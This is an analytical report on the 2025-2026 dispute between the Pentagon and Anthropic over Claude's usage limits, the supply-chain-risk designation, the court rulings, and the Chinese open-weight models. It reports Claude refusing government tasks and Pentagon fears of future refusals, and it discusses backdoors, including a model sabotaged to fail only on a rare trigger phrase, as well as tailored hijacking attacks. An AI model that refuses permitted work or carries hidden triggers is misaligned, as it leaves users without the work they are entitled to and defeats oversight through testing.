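Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* warns against assuming that the United States can lock in its advantage in chips, cloud computing and models. It divides AI technology into eight layers, from raw materials to finished applications, and finds that only China has a credible path to being largely self-sufficient in all of them. American chips depend on factories and equipment in Asia and Europe, and China dominates the supply of magnets and batteries, which go into drones and robots. Rhodium proposes a coalition of allied countries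 with enough combined demand to support suppliers outside China.

Rhodium and JPMorganChase both describe China as betting on adoption. China's government wants AI agents and devices to reach more than 70 percent penetration of the economy by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030, though Rhodium calls these targets vague. Cheap open-weight models also help China win users abroad. If China's bet is right, a country six months behind at the frontier can still gain more from AI than the leader, because more of its factories, offices and military units use it.

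Chinese firms seem to be winning many of the cheap, routine tasks, while American firms still earn most of the money that pays for the next model. On OpenRouter, a service that directs developers' requests to hundreds of models, seven of the ten most-used models in August 2026 were Chinese. But closed models took 96 percent of the revenue there between May and September 2025, and most people who use Claude do not go through OpenRouter. American firms' revenue helps sustain the country's lead for as long as customers have enough difficult work to justify the higher price.

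American companies are among those switching to Chinese models. In April 2026, the chairmen of two House committees opened an inquiry into companies' use of Chinese AI with letters to Airbnb and Anysphere, the maker of Cursor. They added the delivery company DoorDash in July. The House Select Committee on China acknowledges in *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026) that Chinese models can offer competitive performance, lower costs and more freedom to customise.

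In a November report, House chairmen called US companies' use of Chinese open-weight models a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). They recommended keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open-weight models to compete with them.

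The risk depends partly on how a company uses the model. A firm that runs it on its own servers need not send any data to China, and the developer cannot switch it off. But the model may still be easier to manipulate. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 resisted every publicly known attack meant to hijack it during tasks, but that new attacks tailored to the model succeeded more easily than they did against closed American models. The firm also has no guarantee that it will get the next version. Alibaba has recently kept more of its models closed. If a Chinese developer stopped releasing free weights, an American firm that had built its product on them would face the same switching costs as a Pentagon office that has built its work around Claude.

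## December 2025 to September 2026: the Pentagon and Anthropic disagree over terms of use

By late 2025, the Pentagon depended on Claude for a good deal of classified work. It had used Claude Gov through the platforms of Anthropic's partners since March 2025. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and kills people without a human decision. An August 2026 order from the US District Court for the Northern District of California gives the fullest account of the dispute. The court found no sign that the Pentagon considered Anthropic a supply-chain risk before March 2026.

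In the autumn of 2025, during talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and let the department, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. From 4 December to 4 March, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged arguments and draft contract language by email with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief.

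On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. A supplier that signs such a clause has no contractual right to object to a lawful use it thinks unwise. The order also made a compromise harder, because any exception for Anthropic would now go against a department-wide policy.

### Missile defence and the veto

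Hegseth and Michael argued that no supplier should have a veto over military operations. *Pentagon's chief tech officer says he clashed with AI company Anthropic* (WTOP News, 2026) summarises a March podcast in which Michael imagined having 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. He said a human operator might not be able to pick out the target by eye, and an automatic counterattack in space would put few people at risk. He also asked who could object to a laser that shot down drones on its own while soldiers slept nearby. Michael wanted a "reliable, steady partner" for such work because China could develop the same weapons.

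Amodei's main argument was that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, which Anthropic had concluded from training and testing it. Language models sometimes make mistaken judgments or act in ways their developers did not intend. This is more dangerous when they act with little supervision, and in warfare a mistake could be very grave. In an email on 15 January, Amodei wrote that the proposed limits were based on knowledge of how the models fail and were not meant to second-guess the Pentagon's expertise in running operations.

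The two sides may have been closer on missile defence than their public statements suggested. Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, reports two accounts of an early December conversation. People familiar with the administration said Michael asked whether Anthropic would refuse to help stop missiles heading for the United States, and Amodei replied that the Pentagon should check with the company during the attack. Anthropic called this "patently false" and said every draft it proposed would have allowed missile defence. Michael gave a similar account in a court declaration, saying Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon to call in real time if it needed an exception.

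A rule that requires a phone call is useless when a commander has only 90 seconds to respond, whereas an exception written into the contract causes no delay. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

Even a written exception needs interpreting, though, and the Pentagon's argument is strongest on this point. An exception for missile defence might or might not cover a swarm of drones attacking a ship. If the wording is unclear, a cautious contractor may ask Anthropic before going ahead. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that sided with the Pentagon, similarly argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a military faces operational uncertainty when a supplier of critical AI reserves control over lawful uses. An "any lawful use" clause also needs interpreting, but the Pentagon's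 own lawyers do that.

Doubts about Claude's reliability were a weaker reason for a contractual ban than Anthropic suggested. The Pentagon, which tests each new version anyway, could have kept Claude out of weapons until it passed suitable tests. But this would have worked only if the Pentagon had good tests for autonomous warfare and abided by the results, neither of which Anthropic could have checked.

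### Surveillance with commercial data

Amodei argued that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible. Anthropic also worried that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended.

The disagreement was largely about commercial data, according to New York Times and Atlantic reports summarised in The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic-Pentagon breakdown*. Michael wanted permission to collect and process unclassified commercial data on Americans, including their locations and browsing histories. The Atlantic also listed search histories, questions people had asked chatbots, and credit card transactions. Anthropic offered to let the National Security Agency use Claude on classified material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. In return, it asked for a legally binding promise that the commercial data would be off limits,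 and the Pentagon refused.

A single location record reveals little about a person, but an analyst can learn a great deal by matching it with card payments and searches. This work is slow, so agencies can do it for only a few people. A model could do it for millions, and an "any lawful use" clause allows this if no law forbids it.

The Pentagon answered that it would use the models only for legal purposes, and a senior official told Albergotti that the dispute had "nothing to do with" surveillance or autonomous weapons. Reports of the final talks cast doubt on the official's claim. A better objection to Anthropic's position is that Congress should fix a gap in surveillance law, since it can bind every agency and supplier, while a promise in one company's contract covers only that company's model. Anthropic could reply that Congress had not acted yet, and that the company was deciding only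 what its own product should do.

It is also unclear how firmly the Pentagon objected to such restrictions. OpenAI said in July that its Pentagon contracts do not allow its technology to be used for mass domestic surveillance or for directing autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### 24 to 27 February

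Amodei met Hegseth at the Pentagon on 24 February. According to an account that the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. But he said the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until about 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions.

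On 26 February, Amodei replied in a public statement that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to any particular operation. But he said the company "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted.

As talks continued on Friday morning, Anthropic learned that Hegseth's team would drop phrases such as "as appropriate", which the company thought would let the Pentagon reinterpret its promises later. By the afternoon, the two sides still had not agreed on commercial data. At 3:47 p.m., more than an hour before the deadline, President Donald Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon.

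Hegseth followed at 5:14 p.m., directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and telling every company that did business with the military to end all commercial activity with Anthropic. He also said Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic later pointed out in court that the Pentagon was contradicting itself by telling other contractors that Claude was too risky to use while requiring Anthropic to keep supplying it.

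The Pentagon and Anthropic kept negotiating after Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The two sides never reached a deal. Anthropic sued, and two federal courts later reached opposite conclusions about two parallel designations.

### What Anthropic could do to Claude

Michael set out the Pentagon's security concerns in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation if the company thought the military had crossed one of its "redlines". He also wrote that the model might get worse as Anthropic introduced new data, and that it could contain hidden biases or backdoors.

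Anthropic could not see, alter or shut down a model it had already delivered, and the government eventually dropped the claim that Anthropic could tamper with one. A deployed copy of Claude also does not get worse by itself. A supplier that did have such control over delivered models could do more harm than SpaceX could by limiting Starlink in Ukraine.

Anthropic could not tell whether the Pentagon was keeping to the contract. After American forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January, an Anthropic employee asked Palantir what part Claude had played, according to Albergotti. A Palantir executive took the question as disapproval and reported it to the Pentagon. Anthropic denied expressing any concern, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the February directives that the company had no objection.

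A strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, killed more than 100 people. In June, Amodei did not know whether the military had used Claude in the attack, according to Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*. Anthropic would have difficulty vetoing an operation it did not know about. Its power lay in deciding which terms to sign and which model to supply next.

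The Pentagon had better grounds to worry about the next model. Anthropic openly trains Claude to avoid some tasks, and a future version might refuse something the Pentagon considered necessary. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, reports that in September a majority of the federal appeals court in Washington found this fear reasonable. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's commentary, adds that the majority considered it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. The majority also relied on past refusals, although Anthropic had since resolved them.

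Testing reduces this risk but can't remove it. If evaluators give a new model 1,000 realistic requests and it refuses none, they can be about 95 percent confident that it would refuse fewer than 3 in every 1,000 requests of that kind. If users send 100,000 such requests a day, the test result is still consistent with nearly 300 refusals a day. The calculation also applies only to requests like those in the test. A developer that wanted to sabotage a model could train it to fail only on a rare phrase that evaluators would be very unlikely to try.

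The same is true of any developer's model, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than other AI models whose workings nobody can fully inspect. The government saw Anthropic as different because the Pentagon no longer trusted it. The district court thought this distrust came mainly from Anthropic's public criticism. It found no articulable basis for believing that the company had tried to interfere with operations or planned to.

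Government lawyers told the court that, whatever the contract allowed, Anthropic could secretly change a model's behaviour before delivering it. The "any lawful use" clause would not have removed that risk. If the Pentagon feared this, it needed better tests, access to the training process or a different supplier.

### Taking Claude out

On 5 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems and networks. The instruction also covered defence contractors' work for the Pentagon. Later that month, a judge suspended the February directives and the designation challenged in her court, but left the Pentagon free to change suppliers lawfully.

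Civilian agencies stopped using Claude much faster than the Pentagon did. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude immediately, and the Treasury removed Anthropic's models within about a week. One of Anthropic's commercial partners switched to a competing model to keep serving the Food and Drug Administration. An agency that uses Claude mainly as a chatbot can block it and give staff a different chatbot. The Pentagon had connected Claude to other software, and it was also fighting a war. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, the day after Hegseth announced the phase-out.

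Analysts used the Maven Smart System to look through satellite images and drone video, according to BBC sources cited in TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*. The data then went to Claude and other language models, which helped identify possible targets and prepare one-page reports for senior officers. A replacement for Claude therefore had to work with Maven's data and produce reports that officers could rely on.

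On 10 September, Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said all the work in Maven had moved "months ago". According to Vincent, Michael also said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok far faster than either.

The Pentagon told the BBC on 5 October that it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products", about a month after its deadline. People familiar with the matter said it had still been using Claude the previous week for research, intelligence and operations against Iran, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. They called Claude a critical tool for sorting through huge amounts of information. A former senior defence official recalled that when Hegseth first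 gave the order, there was concern about moving to OpenAI and other suppliers.

These accounts are hard to reconcile fully. Maven's main functions may have moved off Claude early while other teams kept using it, which would fit Michael's figure of 90 percent. But the BBC's sources also described Claude as part of Maven and did not make clear when that ended. Lauren Kahn, the former Pentagon official, took the delay as evidence that these systems are "not just plug and play".

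Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said in October that Claude had "already been replaced" with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). He named models from xAI, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia as the replacements. Palantir sells Maven partly on the promise that customers can change models, so it had a commercial reason to call the switch easy. Toh and Mullins wrote two weeks later that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement. Nobody has published a test comparing Claude with its replacements on the same military tasks, and users' preferences for speed or style do not show which model makes fewer serious mistakes.

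Michael went further on 4 November, saying it had not been hard to stop using Anthropic's models, according to Hindustan Times' *U.S. Was Unprepared for Drone Warfare, Pentagon's Emil Michael Says*. He also said that the military was still conservative about using AI in war, and that finding targets depended more on intelligence reports, satellite images and human investigation. If so, Claude may have been fairly easy to replace because it did less than outsiders assumed. Sankar claimed a much larger role for AI in targeting, saying in October that planning 1,000 strikes in a day used to take 50 people two weeks and now took one person four hours. If commanders now depend on anything like that speed, replacing Claude with a worse model could do serious damage.

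On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael told CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him complaining that Anthropic's terms forbade battlefield management and weapons development. The district court, however, found that only the restrictions on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare remained in dispute, and that Anthropic already allowed offensive cyber operations. Michael may have meant other restrictions that Anthropic had offered to drop.

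When CNBC asked whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, Michael said it was not using the model for "war activities", supply-chain work or the things Anthropic refused to do. His answer is narrower than the Pentagon's October statement that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, and does not rule out other uses.

### Which kinds of dependence mattered

The dispute mainly shows that the Pentagon depended on Anthropic's usage policy. The policy was only a contractual limit, but it still bound the Pentagon and its contractors. If they had ignored the restrictions and Anthropic had found out, it could have gone to court or withheld its next model.

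The Pentagon asked for new terms. Anthropic's two restrictions were already in the agreement, and it offered to give up most of the others. The dispute was not what economists call hold-up, because Anthropic did not use the Pentagon's reliance on Claude to demand a higher price or stricter limits. Lock-in still helped Anthropic refuse, since the Pentagon needed about seven months to remove a model that Hegseth wanted gone, but it did not save the contract.

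The dispute provides more limited evidence about continued supply. Anthropic never threatened to withdraw Claude, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The case therefore shows how long a planned change of supplier can take when the old supplier cooperates and its model keeps running. It doesn't show what would happen if a developer suddenly refused to provide new models during a war, or if the military used a model through the developer's own cloud and lost access overnight.

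The Pentagon also depended on how Anthropic chose to train Claude, but it is unclear how much this mattered in practice. The best-documented refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the commercial version of Claude, and the district court found no evidence of sabotage in Claude Gov.

The Pentagon lost Claude even though Anthropic wanted to keep working with it under the existing restrictions. Google's managers, by contrast, chose to leave Project Maven in 2018. In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon may choose its contractors and negotiate its terms. By October, Michael was ruling out Anthropic's return, according to Stan's *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (2026).

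## March to December 2026: the courts and the government's power over a supplier

Anthropic would have had little to sue over if Hegseth had only ended its contract. But he also barred the department's contractors from using Claude in their work for it, and he had earlier threatened to force the company to supply the Pentagon. Three laws were involved, two of which let the Pentagon exclude a supplier it considers a security risk. The third, the Defense Production Act, lets the president order firms to produce what national defence needs.

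### Two laws for excluding a supplier

The older exclusion law, 10 U.S.C. 3252, dates from a time when Congress feared that someone might hide malicious code in computer equipment the Pentagon bought on the world market. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage or subversion by foreign intelligence services, terrorists or other hostile groups. The law covers sensitive systems such as those used for intelligence or commanding troops. It doesn't let the defence secretary bar a firm from working with other agencies, or tell contractors to stop all dealings with it.

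The newer law is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, or 41 U.S.C. 4713. The table compares the two laws, using the California court's order and the appeals court's opinion.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | The same kinds of sabotage, extracting data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
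| Warning to the supplier | The law does not require one | Required in advance, unless an urgent security interest justifies delay |
| Where the supplier can sue | An ordinary federal court | Only the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit |

Under either law, the secretary must first find in writing that exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Hegseth used both laws against Anthropic on 3 March, so the company had to sue in two courts.

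### Forcing a firm to supply a model

The Defense Production Act lets the president require any firm capable of filling a national defence order to accept it and put it ahead of other customers' orders. In 2020, Trump used the Act to order General Motors to make ventilators. In 2023, the Biden administration used a separate part of the Act, on collecting information from industry, to make AI developers report on their largest training runs. Trump revoked the executive order behind that requirement in January 2025.

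The government would have a fairly good case for using the Act to obtain the version of Claude that Anthropic already sold. Its power to obtain Claude without the usage policy is much less clear. Commerce Department regulations let a firm reject a priority order if the buyer won't meet the firm's regularly established terms of sale, as long as the firm treats its customers alike. Anthropic could argue that its two restrictions were such terms, since they had always applied to the Pentagon. The government could reply that the rule is about ordinary commercial matters such as payment, and that the Act gives the president broader powers than the regulations do.

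An order to retrain Claude so that it refused less would be harder still to defend. The same regulations let a firm reject an order for something it does not supply, and a retrained model would arguably be a new product. The government could point to Trump's order that General Motors, a carmaker, build ventilators, although the company was already preparing to build them when he gave the order. Anthropic could also argue that training a model involves choices about what it should say, and that the First Amendment stops the government from dictating those choices. Courts have not settled to what extent a model's output counts as its developer's speech.

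Neither court had to answer these questions. Lawfare reported that by 27 February the administration had apparently dropped the threat in favour of exclusion. Compulsion might not have worked well anyway. The Act's criminal penalties, a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison, would give executives a strong reason to obey. But an order can't easily make researchers do their best work on a model they object to building, and they could resign.

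The threat to use the Act later hurt the government's case in California. Judge Rita Lin reasoned that using it would have meant Anthropic was essential to national security, which is hard to reconcile with calling the company a threat. She makes a good point about Hegseth's motives, but a supplier can be both essential and a threat, because an untrustworthy developer could do more damage the more the Pentagon needs its model.

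### The California ruling

On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She held that the company did not fit the older law's definition of a supply-chain risk, because that law covers covert acts by an adversary, and Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly and argued for them. She noted that many technology suppliers could hide something harmful in an update, and found that Anthropic stood out only because it had asked questions and explained its refusal in public.

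The Pentagon had also broken its own rules, which required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Emil Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating the contract with Anthropic, and finished one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. Hegseth's letters to Congress left out the required discussion of less intrusive measures.

Lin's most serious finding was that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. To win on this point, the company had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. Michael's memorandum supplied some of the evidence by listing Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. Trump and Hegseth also announced their measures the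 day after Amodei published his refusal.

The government answered that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the contract terms privately. Hegseth's threat on 24 February, two days before Amodei's statement, supports this, because he said he would impose the designation unless Anthropic accepted "all lawful uses". But the dispute was already in the news by then, and Lin found no mention of a supply-chain risk in the record from before the dispute became public.

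The evidence of retaliation is strongest for the broadest measures. Hegseth's lawyers conceded that no statute allowed him to tell military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic. Retaliation is harder to establish for the narrower decision to keep Claude out of Pentagon systems, because a department that wanted unrestricted use had an obvious reason to replace a supplier that wouldn't allow it.

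Lin set aside the designation under the older law and granted an injunction against the other measures. Anthropic lost one claim, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers by telling agencies to stop using Claude. The ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying from Anthropic by lawful means.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The D.C. Circuit had been less sympathetic from the start. On 8 April, it refused to suspend the designation under the newer law while the case went on. The three judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but described it as mostly financial. They were unwilling to manage how the Pentagon obtained "vital AI technology during an active military conflict", according to MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic's Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*.

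In their briefs, government lawyers argued that courts owe a defence secretary the most deference when he predicts a threat to national security. Anthropic replied that Hegseth's prediction kept changing. He had first claimed that the company could interfere with Claude during an operation, then abandoned that claim and said his "true concern" was hidden limits in future models. Law&Crime's *Judges to decide if Pete Hegseth's 'retreat' should doom 'textbook retaliation' campaign* quotes Anthropic describing the designation as "in search of a justification".

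On 25 September, the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. The decision depended largely on the meaning of "manipulate". Anthropic argued that Congress must have meant manipulation with a bad motive, because the word comes at the end of a list that includes sabotage and malicious tampering. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority disagreed because people can manipulate something without bad intent, and because the statute addresses what a supplier does to a product's function rather than why.

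Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and a refusal changes how the product works for the user. Katsas therefore called manipulation a "certainty" rather than just a risk, though he accepted that Anthropic acted with "noble intentions", as quoted in RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026).

The majority has a reasonable textual argument. Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where the older law said "an adversary", and one item on the newer list, extracting data, need not be malicious. But on this reading, every developer of a frontier model manipulates its product, because each trains its models to refuse some requests. In EdgeRunner's tests, a public OpenAI model refused military queries far more often than Claude did. The definition would then hardly limit whom the Pentagon may exclude. The main remaining limit would be that the secretary must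 find exclusion necessary, and judges are reluctant to question that finding.

The two courts also drew different conclusions from the same events. The majority thought Claude's past refusals and the dispute over its use in an overseas operation had reasonably left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would work when needed. Lin found no sign in the refusals or the dispute that Anthropic had tried to interfere with the Pentagon's work. Katsas asked whether the Pentagon had grounds for worry, which takes much less evidence than showing that Anthropic might commit sabotage.

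The courts' constitutional rulings are harder to reconcile. The majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI policy. It also found that the company had received prompt notice and a fair chance to respond afterwards. Lin, who was considering a wider set of measures, found retaliation and a lack of due process.

### The dissent

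Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee, dissented. At the hearing in May, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" and said she saw no evidence that Anthropic was a bad actor, according to Law&Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*.

Accounts of her dissent conflict. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse summarises her as arguing that Anthropic did fall within the law's definition of a supply-chain risk. Her dissent on this point would then be odd, so the summary has probably dropped the word "not". MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her. She wrote that a contractor would now have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk becoming an official national security threat, and "I cannot agree that this is the scenario the Congress had in mind". In her view, Congress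 was worried about dangers such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not about an American company openly building safety limits into its product.

### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing, either by the same three judges or by the full D.C. Circuit. It argues that the majority turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic also objects to the majority's treatment of the law's advance notice requirement. The majority had considered any procedural failings harmless because a warning would not have changed Hegseth's decision. If courts generally accept that reasoning, officials can skip the hearing when they have already made up their minds, which is when a supplier most needs one.

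Frazier (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, even though Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat. The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That claim is hard to accept because the two sides disagree about whether the law covers nearly every software supplier.

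The full D.C. Circuit may well rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) considers a rehearing likely, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive branch. Three cases are a small sample, though, and the court had not announced a decision when Morse wrote on 20 November.

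### What contractors may do now

For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it. Contractors can use Claude in their work for other customers, and Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's business with civilian agencies.

The two kinds of work can be hard to keep apart. Suppose a software company uses Claude to write code for an airline and later wants to put some of that code into a product for the Pentagon. It has to find out which parts Claude helped write and whether they count as a use of Claude. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to look for both direct and indirect uses and to check carefully what they are certifying.

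A cautious company may decide this is too much trouble. Lawyers at Blank Rome suggest that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. The narrower exclusion could therefore have some of the same effect as Hegseth's wider boycott, which had no legal basis.

### Does the power drive firms away from defence work?

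Anthropic had much broader support than the government in the D.C. Circuit. Former defence secretary Leon Panetta, retired senior officers, 149 former judges and the American Civil Liberties Union backed the company in amicus briefs, in which outsiders advise a court. So did employees of OpenAI and Google, in a personal capacity, although their employers stood to gain from Anthropic's exclusion. The court's opinion lists only one amicus for the government, Joel Thayer.

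The Industry Trade Associations (2026) supported Anthropic in that court too. In California, trade groups had told Lin that the government's actions led to terminated contracts and frozen partnerships, and that some of their members would have to re-engineer products to keep their Pentagon business. They also feared that the government could treat their members the same way without findings or process. After the September ruling, one of the groups, CCIA, repeated the complaint about uncertainty in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

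For a frontier developer, the argument depends on how much a designation would cost. Suppose a firm earns $50 million a year in profit from Pentagon work, and a designation would cost it $2 billion. If that work raises the chance of a designation by 2.5 percentage points a year, the expected loss equals the profit. If a designation would cost only $200 million, the chance would have to rise by 25 percentage points a year to cancel the profit.

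Anthropic told the California court that the full measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. That estimate assumed it would lose its business with all federal agencies and defence contractors, but the injunction prevented much of this loss. More than a hundred business customers had also contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue had kept growing in the spring. Lin gave this little weight because her preliminary injunction was already protecting the company. The effect the full measures would have had is therefore unknown.

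A developer that stayed out of defence work would have less to lose, but it would still face some risk. The newer law applies to "any person", so the Pentagon could exclude a model that reaches it only inside another company's product. Firms that supply the military might then stop buying from the developer.

The case for the Pentagon begins with a buyer's need to be able to turn down a product whose terms limit its operations. Thayer agrees with Lin that invoking national security should not end judicial review, and that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But Thayer thinks Lin's decision gives too little weight to what the Pentagon must be able to demand from a supplier of critical AI. Ending Anthropic's own contract would not have been enough, because other contractors had built Claude into their products.

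Lin answered that ordinary purchasing rules already deal with risky subcontractors. They generally forbid contractors to give subcontracts worth more than $45,000 to a firm the government has barred. That is only a partial answer, because the rule exempts commercial products sold off the shelf, which might include some versions of Claude, and the government would have to bar Anthropic first. More simply, the Pentagon could require in each contract that any AI model in the product be available for all lawful uses. This would exclude Claude on its current terms without calling Anthropic a security threat, and the company could return by changing those terms.

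There is little sign so far that the dispute has driven other large developers away from Pentagon work. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic, and models from several firms have replaced Claude. Defence contractors that used Claude began reviewing their reliance on it before the March injunction, and many looked to end it, but they were dropping a supplier the Pentagon had rejected, not withdrawing from Pentagon work.

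A firm's willingness to object is harder to observe. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* predicts that contractors will be more careful about publicising disputes with the department. This is plausible and may matter more than whether they leave. OpenAI says its contracts also rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon has not designated OpenAI a risk. If OpenAI is describing its terms accurately, a supplier can still get limits on how the military uses its model but has good reason to negotiate them quietly. Congress and the public would then find it harder to learn what the limits are.

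## April to December 2026: more suppliers, open-weight models and restricted releases

The Pentagon signed up more suppliers while it was fighting Anthropic in court. On 1 May 2026, it announced agreements with seven firms to put their AI on its secret and top-secret networks: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX (which by then owned xAI) and the start-up Reflection. It added Oracle a few hours later, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026).

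The eight firms gave the Pentagon only three developers of frontier models to choose from, Google, OpenAI and SpaceX. AWS, Microsoft and Oracle mainly supplied cloud services, Nvidia is chiefly a chip maker, and Reflection had not yet released a model. The Pentagon had already made awards to Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025. OpenAI said its agreement was the one it had announced after the break with Anthropic. Some of the other firms were still finalising their contracts, and the Pentagon did not say what it would pay or when the models would be available. Having three developers was still an improvement, because Anthropic had once been the only main developer with models in classified work.

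### Limits in the new agreements

The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* gives the purpose of the deals as "lawful operational use". Google's contract, the best documented, allows "any lawful government purpose", according to The Next Web. It also states that Google's AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control. But the contract gives Google no right to veto lawful government operations, The Decoder reports. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called the safeguards "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", quoted in Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

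Turner's criticism seems fair. "Should not" is weaker than "must not", and the clause doesn't specify who decides whether human oversight is appropriate. If the Pentagon thought its oversight was good enough, Google would have trouble showing a breach. Anthropic's restrictions, by contrast, were flat prohibitions. The difference helps explain how Google could say it shared Anthropic's red lines while accepting terms close to those Anthropic had refused.

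An Associated Press story carried by Newsmax describes somewhat similar language in another agreement, with a company it does not name. The agreement calls for human oversight of missions in which AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously, and for uses consistent with constitutional rights and civil liberties.

More than 580 Google employees had signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai to refuse classified work, and the company confirmed its deal the next day. In 2018, a much larger protest had led Google to leave Project Maven. Google still turned down some military work in 2026. Bloomberg reported on the day Google confirmed the deal that the company had quietly dropped out of a Pentagon drone-swarm project.

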